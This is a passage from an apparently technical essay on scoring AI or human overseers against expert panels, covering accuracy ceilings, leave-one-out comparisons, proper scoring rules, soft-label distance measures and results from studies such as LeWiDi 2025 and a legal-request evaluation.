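An expected accuracy of 0.60 could be excellent or poor, depending on how often the experts agree. An overseer's highest possible score on a question is the share of experts who gave the most common answer, so the highest possible score on a test is the average of those shares. A second benchmark is the expected score of a fellow expert, who gives each answer as often as the panel's population does. If a share s of experts give an answer, the fellow expert gives it with probability s and a random expert matches it with probability s, so that answer adds s² to the expected score. The total is the sum of the squared shares, which for a 60/40 split is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

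| Split among all experts | Always the plurality answer | Fellow expert | Coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60/40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 80/20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 95/5 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| 100/0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The fellow expert's expected score never exceeds the ceiling, because the sum of squares is a weighted average of the shares and an average can't exceed its largest member. On any contested question with a clear favourite, it is below the ceiling. Researchers sometimes overlook this gap and treat the agreement among experts as the limit. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had five people and six AI judges compare 120 pairs of AI-written answers. On a measure of agreement where chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, each person scored between 0.299 and 0.407 against the other four, and the best AI judge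 scored 0.316 against all five. Casu and colleagues conclude that human disagreement sets the ceiling on the task. Disagreement does set a ceiling, but it is higher than the scores people get against each other, and a judge that reliably predicted the most popular verdict could score higher than all five annotators.

The same gap makes some claims of superhuman performance less impressive than they sound. *Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, evaluates a model by how much it disagrees with experts, relative to how much the experts disagree with each other. They report that their models exceeded even the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. On a 60/40 question, an overseer who gives the plurality answer disagrees with a random expert 40% of the time, while two random experts disagree 48% of the time. So an overseer can beat every expert on such a measure by knowing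 what most of them would say, even if it knows nothing about the subject that they don't.

The ceiling is also hard to estimate from a small panel. If experts are evenly divided on a yes/no question, the true ceiling is 0.50, but a panel of five always has a majority of at least three, and the largest vote share in such panels averages 0.69. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured the effect on texts that an average of 3.41 people had labelled for emotion. With seven emotion categories, simple vote counts implied that even a perfect predictor would be wrong 25.8% of the time. A method that corrects for the small number of annotators gave 39.1%. A classifier with an expected accuracy of 0.61 would therefore be at the corrected ceiling but 13 points below the uncorrected one. Inoshita recommends splitting the annotators into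 two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier, so that chance majorities in one group don't count as real agreement in the other.

### Leaving out an expert's own vote

To tell whether an overseer judges as well as an expert, the experimenter has to score the experts too, but every expert on the panel helped set the label. On the 4–1 question, the four who said yes score 0.80 each and the dissenter scores 0.20, for an average of 0.68. These scores count each expert's match with their own vote. Without that vote, each yes-voter matches three of the other four experts and scores 0.75, the dissenter matches none and scores 0, and the average falls to 0.60. In general, if experts average L with their own votes left out, including those votes raises the average by (1 − L)/n on a panel of n. An overseer has no vote on the panel, so its score doesn't get this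 increase.

In *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test*, Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues (2023) measured how much experts' scores rise when their own votes count towards the answer key. Fourteen experts rated how appropriate a health worker's behaviour was in 32 situations involving French-speaking minorities in Canada. Their average score was 81.92% with their own votes included and 76.16% without. The test gives credit relative to the plurality answer, so these percentages aren't expected accuracies, but including an expert's own vote inflates both measures. A candidate who scored 79% would be below the expert average if experts' own votes were included and above it if they weren't. Deschênes and colleagues note that published studies of such tests have not always reported which method they used. The experts' scores also varied widely, from 52.19% to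 85.31% with their own votes left out, so "as good as an expert" is a loose standard even after the correction.

The dermatology comparison in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* left out each doctor in turn for this reason. Its results depend on what counts as a match. The loosest measure requires naming at least one condition that either colleague listed. The left-out dermatologist did so 74.4% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so 68.4% of the time. The strictest measure compares only the top diagnosis with the colleagues' combined first choice, and on it the dermatologist scored 28.6% and the model 29.1%. The paper accurately describes the strict result as parity, but this is weak evidence of the model's skill because the dermatologists themselves matched their colleagues less than a third of the time.

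In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn the method into a formal test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. They leave out one annotator and, for each item, compute the share of the others who agree with the model and the share who agree with the annotator left out. They then count how often the model's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. After repeating this for every annotator, they accept the model if it wins a significance test against at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when rating colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

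Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge who always returns the annotators' majority vote gets a perfect result, so the test measures how well a model predicts the group. They also give the model an allowance for being cheaper than a person, which they set at 0.2 when the annotators are experts. Given enough items, a model that did at least as well as the expert on 75% of them could therefore pass even if the expert did at least as well as the model on 90%. Accepting that shortfall to save money may be sensible for someone labelling a large collection of texts, but an experimenter who wants to know whether a model can supervise a more capable system would usually want to detect it.

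Resnick and colleagues measure an overseer by its rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel whose combined judgment scores as well as the overseer when both are compared with the same held-out raters. On questions that split experts 60/40, one expert has an expected accuracy of 0.52. The majority vote of three experts scores 0.530, that of five scores 0.537, and no panel can score above 0.60. An overseer that scores 0.53 therefore has a rater equivalence of three. When scores rise this slowly with panel size, a small error in the overseer's score can produce a large error in its rater equivalence.

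The same classifier can get quite different rater equivalence values. *Ex Machina* (2016) reports that its program for detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments is as good as having three annotators label each comment. Resnick and colleagues put the program's rater equivalence at 7.63 after adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies, and at 4.24 without that adjustment. They used a different sample of comments and scored against one rater at a time, while the original study used a ten-person vote. The method for combining the human answers also matters. By their preferred method, Reddit users' votes predicted which of two pictures people would like about as well as 2.39 raters. A cruder method raised this to 11.41 because it made the human panels worse.

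Leaving out one vote doesn't give a fair comparison on questions that the experimenter selected because the same panel was split. On a 3–2 question, each expert in the majority matches two of the other four, and each expert in the minority matches one. Their average is 0.40, which is worse than a coin flip. This understates the experts' accuracy, because choosing the 3–2 questions selects the cases in which these five people happened to match each other least. Over all the panels that could come from a 60/40 population, the average would be 0.52. To compare an overseer with experts on contested questions, the experimenter needs additional experts who took no part in the vote.

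### Why contested questions hide differences in skill

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "expected accuracy" for the chance that an expert matches the panel's majority answer. In this section, it means the chance of matching a randomly drawn expert. On a question that splits the panel 60/40, an expert's expected accuracy is 0.60 in the paper's sense and 0.52 in this section's. An overseer who always gives the plurality answer would score 1.00 in the paper's sense and 0.60 in this section's.

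In their model, each of an expert's answers is the toss of a biased coin. If 60% of experts give the majority answer to a question, another expert has a 60% chance of giving it too. Over 100 such questions, the expert's score follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard error of about 5 points. The chance of scoring at least 80% is 0.000016. On questions where 90% of experts agree, the chance is 99%. A random guesser averages 50% on both sets, so the expert leads by 40 points on the 90/10 questions but by only 10 on the 60/40 questions. Small tests make the two even harder to tell apart. On ten questions, a guesser has a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, and an expert on 60/40 questions has only a 17% chance.

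Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had independently marked 500 of the X-rays for findings such as an enlarged heart, and three others had read the same images. When all five agreed, the other three matched them 95% of the time on average. When the five split 3–2, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

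(Raw vote shares did rather well here. The uniform prior from the previous section would have predicted 6/7, or 86%, after a 5–0 vote and 4/7, or 57%, after a 3–2 vote, both too low. Radiologists agree more than that prior assumes.)

They then asked several AI models about the same images. The table gives the accuracy of the three radiologists and of Gemini 3, measured against the majority answer of the original five.

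| Finding | Reader | 3–2 vote | 4–1 vote | 5–0 vote | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | radiologists | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| | Gemini 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Lung opacity | radiologists | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| | Gemini 3 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Support devices | radiologists | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| | Gemini 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

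The clearest case is support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The model trails the radiologists by 26 points on images where the panel was unanimous and by only 5 where it split 3–2. Panel disagreement also distorts comparisons between models. The older Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on the 3–2 images but worse on the unanimous ones.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. For an enlarged heart, it emphasises F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real findings a reader catches with the share of reported findings that are real. The model's F1 was almost equal to the radiologists' over all the images, 0.66 against 0.68, but half as high on the unanimous ones, 0.35 against 0.70. Only six of the 162 unanimous images, about 3.7%, showed an enlarged heart. The mammogram and sentence-pair data had no additional experts, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one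 by picking at random from the labels that had set the key. By construction, this simulated expert scores 100% on the unanimous items.

The model also allows that an overseer could do well on contested questions. It describes readers who vote as the panel does, and an overseer who could predict the plurality answer would beat them. In practice, the key is unreliable on these questions, which limits scores. Four language models matched the key on 50% to 64% of sentence pairs with a 3–2 vote. But the larger panels of Nie and colleagues overturned a quarter to a third of such keys, so even a perfect predictor of popular opinion would have matched only about 70% of them.

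Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results for each level of agreement separately, along with the number of items, the number of experts and the share of positive cases. They consider this essential when the experts' own scores are low, and advise against drawing conclusions from an overall score below 80% on yes/no questions. The share of positive cases matters because F1 falls when positives are rare, even for good experts. If 1% of cases are positive and an expert matches the majority 90% of the time, the expected F1 is only 0.15. An overseer looking for rare faults in an AI's work would face the same problem.

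They also argue that soft labels don't solve the problem, since no metric can separate an expert from a guesser if the experts are evenly divided. That is true, but a soft label does change how much those questions count. On yes/no questions with the same split, expected accuracy depends only on the share s of the plurality answer and on the fraction a of questions on which the overseer gave it:

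expected accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

Within one level of agreement, expected accuracy ranks overseers exactly as the majority-vote key does. Across levels, it gives contested questions less weight. For the support devices in the table, the radiologists score 0.89 and Gemini 3 scores 0.69, out of a maximum possible 0.92. The gap is still 20 points because most of the images were unanimous. On a test full of 3–2 votes, even a large difference in skill would produce only a small difference in score, and it would be clear only from the separate results for each level of agreement.

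Stratifying has its own drawback. The unanimous questions separate overseers best partly because they are easy, and an overseer who does well on them may still fail on the difficult judgments that oversight is for.

### When a true answer exists but nobody has it

All of this assumes that agreement with experts is worth measuring for its own sake. Resnick and colleagues offer two tests of that assumption. Objectivity means that each question has a true answer, whatever people think of it. Equanimity means that a mistake does the same harm on an obvious question as on a borderline one. Equanimity holds for the patient, because a missed tumour is equally harmful whether or not it was easy to see. It may fail for the hospital, which could face more liability for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have caught.

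The paper recommends expected accuracy when there is no true answer. It also recommends expected accuracy when there is a true answer but obvious mistakes are worse than others, mainly because the measure gives those mistakes more weight and is easy to compute. If there is a true answer and all mistakes are equally bad, the experimenter should score against the true answer. If nobody knows the true answer, the paper concludes that no way of using the panel has a theoretical justification.

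Constructed examples support this conclusion. In one, a classifier is right 99% of the time, while human raters are wrong on 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones. The classifier agrees with a single rater only 74% of the time and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time. Its measured accuracy would be below 99% against any finite panel of fallible raters.

Scoring against a panel can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. In another example, one classifier has a true accuracy of 74% and the other 64%. Against a single rater they score 61.5% and 61.4%, which is barely the right order. Against the majority of three raters they score 63.1% and 63.3%, so the worse classifier ranks higher. Resnick and colleagues built the example to produce a reversal, and the reversal is tiny. The larger worry is that a ten-point difference in true accuracy almost disappears against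 either standard. Much of the better classifier's advantage is on questions where only 54% of raters give the true answer, so being right on them barely raises its score.

Suppose the key is a panel's majority answer, which is right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions. Overseer C is right on all 100, so it matches the key on 90. Overseer D makes the panel's ten mistakes and ten others, so it also matches the key on 90. Both score 90%, but C's true accuracy is 100% and D's is 80%. Even an experimenter who knew that the key was 90% accurate could conclude only that each overseer's true accuracy is between 80% and 100%. To narrow the range, the experimenter would have to know how often the overseer and the panel make the same mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) observes that many benchmarks have reported agreement with annotators as if it were accuracy on the true label.

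Agreement between models and people doesn't by itself show that their labels are correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. All but one older model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the disagreements were mostly on the same texts. They point out that when a model and a person differ, either may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. They favour ambiguity as the main explanation and have some direct evidence for it, since clearer instructions increased agreement. But shared mistakes would also produce high agreement, and clearer instructions can't reveal those.

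Resnick and colleagues call such settings "uncommon in practice". They argue that when nobody can observe the truth, the question is usually a matter of opinion, and that obvious errors are usually more harmful than borderline ones. This is plausible for the comments in their opening example, but much less so for the oversight of AI.

Most oversight experiments assume a true answer, and the tests that Bowman, Kenton, Michael and their colleagues used were meant to have one for every question. Equanimity also fits oversight fairly well, because a security flaw does the same damage whether or not most programmers would have noticed it. If anything, oversight researchers are more concerned with the faults that most experts miss, and expected accuracy penalizes overseers for finding them. If 80% of the panel misses a flaw, an overseer who finds it scores 0.20 and one who misses it scores 0.80.

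Experimenters often choose tasks for which the truth is available, as Elasky and colleagues did with programs that have test cases, and a panel then adds little. Elsewhere, human judgment stands in for the truth. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares a judge model's pass or fail verdicts on AI agents with those of human annotators, in tests for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Whether an agent leaked a piece of information is mostly a matter of fact, but the human verdict is the only standard. The evaluators also excluded tasks that the annotators had marked as not applicable, which were often hard even for people to assess. Calderon and colleagues likewise assume that true labels exist but are unavailable, because the experts who could supply them are too expensive. The combination that Resnick and colleagues consider rare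 is therefore fairly common in this field, and it is normal for an overseer working on problems that nobody else can check.

Their advice to get true answers for at least a sample of the questions still applies, even if those answers are slow or expensive to obtain. In medicine, a biopsy or a long follow-up may provide them. An oversight experimenter can mix in problems with verified solutions and have the panel answer those too. This would show how often the panel is wrong and how often the overseer makes the same mistakes, and both are needed to tell C from D.

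## Scoring stated probabilities against a soft label

Expected accuracy scores chosen answers. If the overseer states a probability instead, the experimenter can score it against each expert's answer and average the scores, or treat the vote shares as a distribution and measure how far the overseer's probabilities are from it. With hundreds of experts, an overseer does best under either method by reporting the true split, but with panels of four or five, some distance measures reward exaggerating that split.

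### A formal definition of propriety

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster states a distribution Q over the possible outcomes, nature reveals the outcome x, and the forecaster pays a penalty S(x, Q). A forecaster whose actual beliefs are P expects to pay S(P, Q), which is the average of S(x, Q) with each outcome weighted by its probability under P. The scoring rule is proper if honesty is always at least as good as any other report:

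S(P, P) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

It is strictly proper if every report other than P has a higher expected penalty.

Any decision problem can be turned into a proper scoring rule. The overseer states a probability, the experimenter takes whichever action would be best if that probability were right, and the overseer's score is the resulting loss. If missing a flaw in an AI's work is nine times as bad as a false alarm, flagging the work is best whenever the probability of a flaw is above 10%, and an overseer can't lower the expected loss by misreporting. But this rule is not strictly proper, because 11% and 99% lead to the same action. Ordinary accuracy is the special case where both errors are equally bad and the threshold is 50%. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, so they also distinguish between reports that lead to the same action.

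When a panel supplies the outcome, it is the answer of an expert drawn at random. A proper scoring rule then encourages overseers to report the share of experts they think would say yes, which may differ from their probability that yes is true. An overseer who thinks 80% of experts would say yes, but that yes is 98.5% likely to be true, should report 0.80 under this rule. The instructions therefore have to make clear which number the experimenter wants.

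### Separating the overseer's error from the panel's disagreement

Let q be the overseer's stated probability of yes and v the vote share for yes. The Brier score is (1 − q)² against each expert who said yes and q² against each who said no. Its average over the panel is

v(1 − q)² + (1 − v)q² = (q − v)² + v(1 − v)

The term (q − v)² is the squared gap between the report and the vote share. The term v(1 − v) depends only on how divided the panel is, so the overseer's report can't change it. On the 4–1 question, it is 0.16. An overseer who reports 80% scores 0.16, and one who reports certainty scores 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Scoring against the single key reverses their order, with 0 for certainty and 0.04 for 80%.

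The average log score is −v ln q − (1 − v) ln(1 − q), the cross-entropy. It splits in the same way:

cross-entropy = [v ln(v/q) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − q))] + [−v ln v − (1 − v) ln(1 − v)]

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the report from the panel, which is zero when q = v and positive otherwise. The rest is the panel's entropy, which ranges from 0 for a unanimous panel to ln 2, or 0.69, for an evenly divided one. On the 4–1 question, the entropy is 0.50. A report of 0.80 scores 0.50, a report of 0.94 scores 0.61, and a report of 1 receives an infinite penalty because one expert said no. Dawid and Musio show more generally that every proper rule has its own entropy, S(P, P), and its own divergence, which is the amount by which a report's expected penalty exceeds that entropy.

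If two overseers answer the same questions, the panel's term adds the same amount to both scores and cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. If they answer different questions, the term can reverse their ranking. Suppose Overseer E gets only questions on which the panel splits 80/20 and gives the majority answer a probability of 0.80 each time. Overseer F gets only unanimous questions and gives the unanimous answer a probability of 0.70. E has an average Brier score of 0.16 and F has 0.09, although E's reports are perfect and F's are all 30 points off. The log score also ranks F ahead of E, with 0.50 for E and 0.36 for F.

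Oversight experiments can easily run into this problem. People can't judge the same question afresh in both a debate and a consultancy, so the two conditions may end up with different questions. Overseers who are free to decline questions will also tend to skip the hard ones. The experimenter should either compare overseers only on shared questions or subtract the panel's term. Subtracting it gives E a score of 0 and leaves F at 0.09.

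Some benchmarks report only the squared gap. Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in MMDM, a test of 28 models that return probabilities over a list of options without writing out any reasoning. On its 703 questions with soft labels, the score is the sum of the squared gaps over all the options. The model with the best accuracy on the ordinary single-answer questions, 76.00%, had an error of 0.2327 on the soft ones. Giving every option the same probability would have produced 0.2051. Another model was right on only 67.17% of the single-answer questions but had the lowest soft-label error, 0.1101. (These soft labels don't come from expert panels. A question might describe a service that works 70% of the time and ask whether a request will succeed, so the correct distribution is known.)

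### Distances between distributions

Language researchers have used several other measures. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists cross-entropy, KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and entropy correlation. Later work added simple distances. In the table, vₖ is the panel's share for answer k, qₖ is the overseer's probability for it, and m is the average of the panel's and overseer's distributions. The last three columns show each measure's values for the 4–1 question.

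| Measure | Definition | Report 0.60 | Report 0.80 | Report 1.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan distance | sum of \|vₖ − qₖ\| | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Euclidean distance | square root of the sum of (vₖ − qₖ)² | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Wasserstein distance | least total of weight × distance moved to turn one distribution into the other | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence | sum of vₖ ln(vₖ/qₖ) | 0.09 | 0 | infinite |
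| Jensen–Shannon divergence | average of the KL divergences of v and q from m, with base-2 logarithms | 0.03 | 0 | 0.11 |

Wasserstein distance is useful when the answers have an order. Suppose a panel unanimously gives a photograph grade 4 on the five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy. One overseer is certain of grade 3 and another is certain of grade 1. Both have a Manhattan distance of 2 from the panel, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3, because the probability has to move one step in the first case and three in the second.

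Jensen–Shannon divergence is never infinite, because the midpoint gives some weight to every answer that either distribution includes. It also stays the same when the two distributions are swapped, while KL divergence can change. Nie and colleagues chose its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, as their main measure for these reasons and because it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

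### Does cross-entropy punish a perfect match?

The main criticism of cross-entropy comes from Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*. They list nine properties a measure should have, such as symmetry, the triangle inequality and equal penalties for errors of equal size. On yes/no questions, they say Manhattan and Euclidean distance have all nine, Jensen–Shannon divergence has six and cross-entropy has two.

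(One of the properties, transitivity, actually fails for Manhattan distance too. It requires that if one report is closer to the panel than another, the two reports are closer to each other than the worse one is to the panel. With a vote share of 0.5 and reports of 0.6 and 0.3, that is false.)

Suppose two systems both match the panel exactly, one on an item with a 50/50 split and the other on an item with a 90/10 split. The first has a cross-entropy of 0.6932 and the second has 0.3251. Rizzi and colleagues call this unfair, since neither system has made any error.

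But these two scores equal the panels' own entropies, so subtracting the entropy from each leaves a KL divergence of zero. Any report that differed from the panel's label on either item would have scored worse. The criticism is right about comparisons across different items, such as E and F, but it is no reason to avoid cross-entropy when everyone answers the same items.

Rizzi and colleagues also recalculated the leaderboards of the SemEval-2023 competition on predicting annotators' vote shares. Replacing cross-entropy with Manhattan distance changed the rank of 79% of the teams, by about two places on average. This is probably because the two measures treat near-certainty differently. Panel entropy can't explain the changes, because the teams on each leaderboard had predicted the same items. The comparison doesn't show which ranking was better.

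Another of their examples shows how large that difference can be. The panel splits 90/10, one system reports 100%, and another reports 70%. The report of 100% is closer to the panel's 90%, but its cross-entropy is given as 2.76, compared with 0.44 for the other. The true penalty is infinite, and the figure of 2.76 comes from replacing the zero probability with one in a trillion. Replacing it with one in a million would have halved the penalty. Scores that include such reports depend heavily on an arbitrary floor, so an experimenter who uses the log score should fix the floor in advance and tell the overseers what it is.

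Whether near-certainty deserves such a heavy penalty depends on what the overseer is for. If 5% of experts would reject an answer, lowering the overseer's stated probability of rejection from 1% to 0.1% raises the squared gap from 0.0016 to 0.0024, but raises the KL divergence from 0.04 to 0.15. KL divergence has an advantage if the overseer's near-certain approvals will go through without further checks. It is a poor choice if some of the dissenting votes are mistakes, since a single misplaced click can dominate the average score.

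The squared gap penalizes equal errors equally and is also proper, though propriety is not among the nine properties. Symmetry matters less, since the panel's votes and the overseer's report have different roles and nobody needs to swap them.

Rizzi and colleagues found that even their preferred distances have faults when there are more than two possible answers. In one example, 70% of a panel chose one answer and 30% chose another. A prediction that put all its weight on the 30% answer had a Euclidean distance of 0.99. A prediction that spread its weight evenly over four answers that nobody had chosen had a distance of 0.91, which is better. The Brier score can also favor spreading weight over answers that nobody chose, because it ranks predictions for one item in the same order as Euclidean distance.

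### What small panels do to a distance

So far, the target has been the panel's vote share. If the panel is a sample from a wider population of experts, the vote share varies by chance, and the best probability to state depends on how the measure treats that variation.

Let θ again be the share of all experts who would answer yes. In a random panel of n experts, the vote share v has a mean of θ and a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. The expected squared gap is therefore

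(q − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)/n

The second term doesn't contain q, so the best report is q = θ and squared distance is proper for a panel of any size, even one expert.

Absolute distance can give an overseer a better score for claiming certainty than for reporting its true estimate. Suppose that 70% of experts would say yes and the experimenter asks only one. An overseer who reports 1.0 has a distance of 0 if the expert says yes and 1 if the expert says no, so its expected distance is 0.30. An overseer who honestly reports 0.70 has a distance of 0.30 with probability 0.7 and 0.70 with probability 0.3, so its expected distance is 0.42.

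The mean of a random quantity minimises the expected squared distance to it, while the median minimises the expected absolute distance. A single expert's vote is 1 with probability 0.7, so its median is 1. With five experts, the vote share moves in steps of 0.2 and its median is 0.80. Reporting 0.80 gives an expected absolute distance of 0.167, compared with 0.173 for the honest report of 0.70.

| Measure | Best report with one expert | Best report with five experts |
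| --- | --- | --- |
| Average Brier score, average log score or squared distance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Manhattan, Euclidean or Wasserstein distance | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence also rewards exaggeration, though less of it. Euclidean distance has the same problem as Manhattan distance because, on a yes/no question, the two differ only by a constant factor. Squaring the Euclidean distance removes the problem.

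The incentive is strongest on questions that are nearly but not quite settled. If 90% of experts would say yes, a panel of five is unanimous 59% of the time, so the median vote share is 1. Reporting 100% instead of 90% then lowers the expected distance from 0.118 to 0.100. With a panel of five, reporting certainty is best whenever more than 87% of experts agree. An overseer trained or selected on this measure would learn to ignore small minorities, even though a 10% chance that an expert would object may be just what the experimenter needs to know.

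Smoothing the votes creates a different bias. With one extra vote for each answer, as in the Dirichlet example, a panel of five drawn from a 70/30 population has an average label of 4.5/7, so the best report under squared distance is 0.64 instead of 0.70. Smoothing makes sense for estimating the population's opinion from a few votes, but an overseer's score should use the raw votes.

Even an honest overseer's squared distance from the soft label has an expected value of θ(1 − θ)/n, which for a 70/30 population is 0.21 with one expert and 0.042 with five. If panel sizes vary, overseers who get items with larger panels will seem more accurate. For panels of at least two, subtracting v(1 − v)/(n − 1) from each squared distance removes this noise on average, although individual items can then have negative scores. It is simpler to average the Brier score over the experts without separating the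 terms. Its expected value is (q − θ)² + θ(1 − θ), whatever the size of the panel. Resnick and colleagues also advise averaging scores instead of labels.

### The 2025 LeWiDi competition

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions that includes the 2023 one. Its third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distance. It did so partly because of the criticisms by Rizzi and colleagues, several of whom also helped organise the competition.

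Fifteen teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the soft label for each item, and the other was to predict how each named annotator had answered. All four datasets had small panels. The table shows the lowest average distance any team achieved on the soft-label task, and the result of always predicting the most frequent distribution in the training data.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators per item | Distance | Best team | Most frequent distribution |
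| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 18,778 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Sentence pairs, with more than one label allowed | 500 | 4 | Manhattan, adapted | 0.233 | 0.595 |

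The overall winner, Opt-ICL, showed a language model examples of an annotator's earlier answers and had it predict that person's answer to the new item. It then combined the predictions for individuals into a soft label. The second- and third-place teams also built their soft labels from predictions of individual annotators. Individual annotators were still hard to predict. On irony, only the winner predicted their answers significantly better than always giving the most frequent answer, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%.

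The organisers judged the new distances intuitive and robust, but neither is proper for panels of this size. With four annotators drawn at random, a model gets its best expected score on a yes/no item by reporting certainty whenever more than 84% of people would give the same answer. One team, PromotionGo, trained its irony model directly on absolute distance and tied for first place on that dataset. This was a sensible way to compete, but it teaches the model to predict the median vote share instead of the mean, which makes its output a less reliable estimate of how people in general would split.

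The same four people labelled every item in the two smallest datasets, so those panels were not fresh samples from a population, and a system could legitimately try to predict exactly how these four would vote. But when the system was unsure, the scoring still favoured the median of its guesses over their mean.

On rating scales, Wasserstein distance can reward a system for hiding the spread of opinion. Suppose people's ratings on a five-point scale are distributed 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the target is one person's rating. Putting all the weight on the middle rating gives an expected distance of 0.8, while reporting the true distribution gives 1.2. Using a panel of four to six people as the target weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The ranked probability score, used in weather forecasting, is a proper alternative. For each point on the scale, it takes the Brier score of the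 stated probability that the rating is at or below that point, then adds up these scores.

It is unclear how much this affected the leaderboard. The gain from exaggerating is small for moderately divided items, and a system that doesn't know the true split has larger sources of error. Rescoring the submissions with squared distances would show how large the effect was.

### Asking lawyers which measure is right

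Another way to choose a measure is to check which one matches expert judgment. Kurniawan and colleagues tried this with requests for legal help that practising lawyers had sorted into 33 areas of law. A request could belong to several areas, and the lawyers often disagreed.

They proposed a measure called soft accuracy, which adds up the smaller of vₖ and qₖ over all the answers. They interpreted it as the proportion of the panel's judgment that the model predicted correctly. On the 4–1 question, a report of 0.80 scores 1, and reports of 0.60 and 1.00 both score 0.80.

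Soft accuracy is 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so it can also reward overconfidence when panels are small. Against one expert drawn from a population split 70/30, an overseer that puts all its probability on the majority answer scores 0.70 on average, while one that reports the true 70/30 split scores 0.58. When an overseer puts all its probability on one answer, soft accuracy equals that answer's vote share, which connects it closely to expected accuracy. For questions with several valid labels, the corresponding measure is soft F1.

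The 18 lawyers made about 1,200 judgments on 445 requests, each time choosing the more accurate of two predicted distributions. The predictions came from models trained in 13 ways. Kurniawan and colleagues turned the lawyers' choices into a score for each training method and checked how well each measure's results correlated with those scores. They did this separately for two language models, RoBERTa and the larger LLaMA 3. The Jensen–Shannon score in the table is 1 minus the divergence, so higher is better.

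| Measure | Correlation for RoBERTa | Correlation for LLaMA 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft F1 | 0.804 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary F1 | 0.787 | 0.002 |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.339 | 0.125 |

Soft F1 did best for RoBERTa, but barely better than ordinary F1, which uses the vote shares only to determine whether each label has a majority. For LLaMA 3, the Jensen–Shannon score did best, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Results from 13 training methods and one legal dataset are not enough to show which of the two soft measures is better.

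It does suggest that entropy correlation is a poor overall score. Kohli used this measure to test whether models were most uncertain where people disagreed most, but it ignores which answers the models and people favour. An overseer who reported 20% whenever the panel's share was 80%, and 40% whenever it was 60%, would have a perfect entropy correlation.

The paper's assessment of the Jensen–Shannon score changed between versions. In an earlier version, the lawyers compared each model's prediction with the panel's actual distribution. That version's abstract states that the new soft measure, soft F1, "correlates best with human preference", but its results show a correlation of 0.692 for the Jensen–Shannon score and only 0.611 for soft F1. The final version uses the new experiment and more cautiously describes soft F1 as one of the best measures. Its conclusion also warns that the Jensen–Shannon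 score can be misleadingly high. Both versions recommend reporting the two measures together and relying on soft F1 when readers need an easily interpreted number.

The warning is based on a proof that soft accuracy cannot exceed the Jensen–Shannon score. If a panel is evenly divided and a model reports 20%, its soft accuracy is 0.70 and its Jensen–Shannon score is 0.93. MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), a summary from a university involved in the research, presents the misleadingly high scores as one of the paper's findings. The problem is mainly one of scale. Even complete certainty would get a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.69 on this item, so 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. Both measures still rank a report of 40% above one of 20%. Publishing a simple baseline's score next to the overseer's would prevent most misunderstandings.

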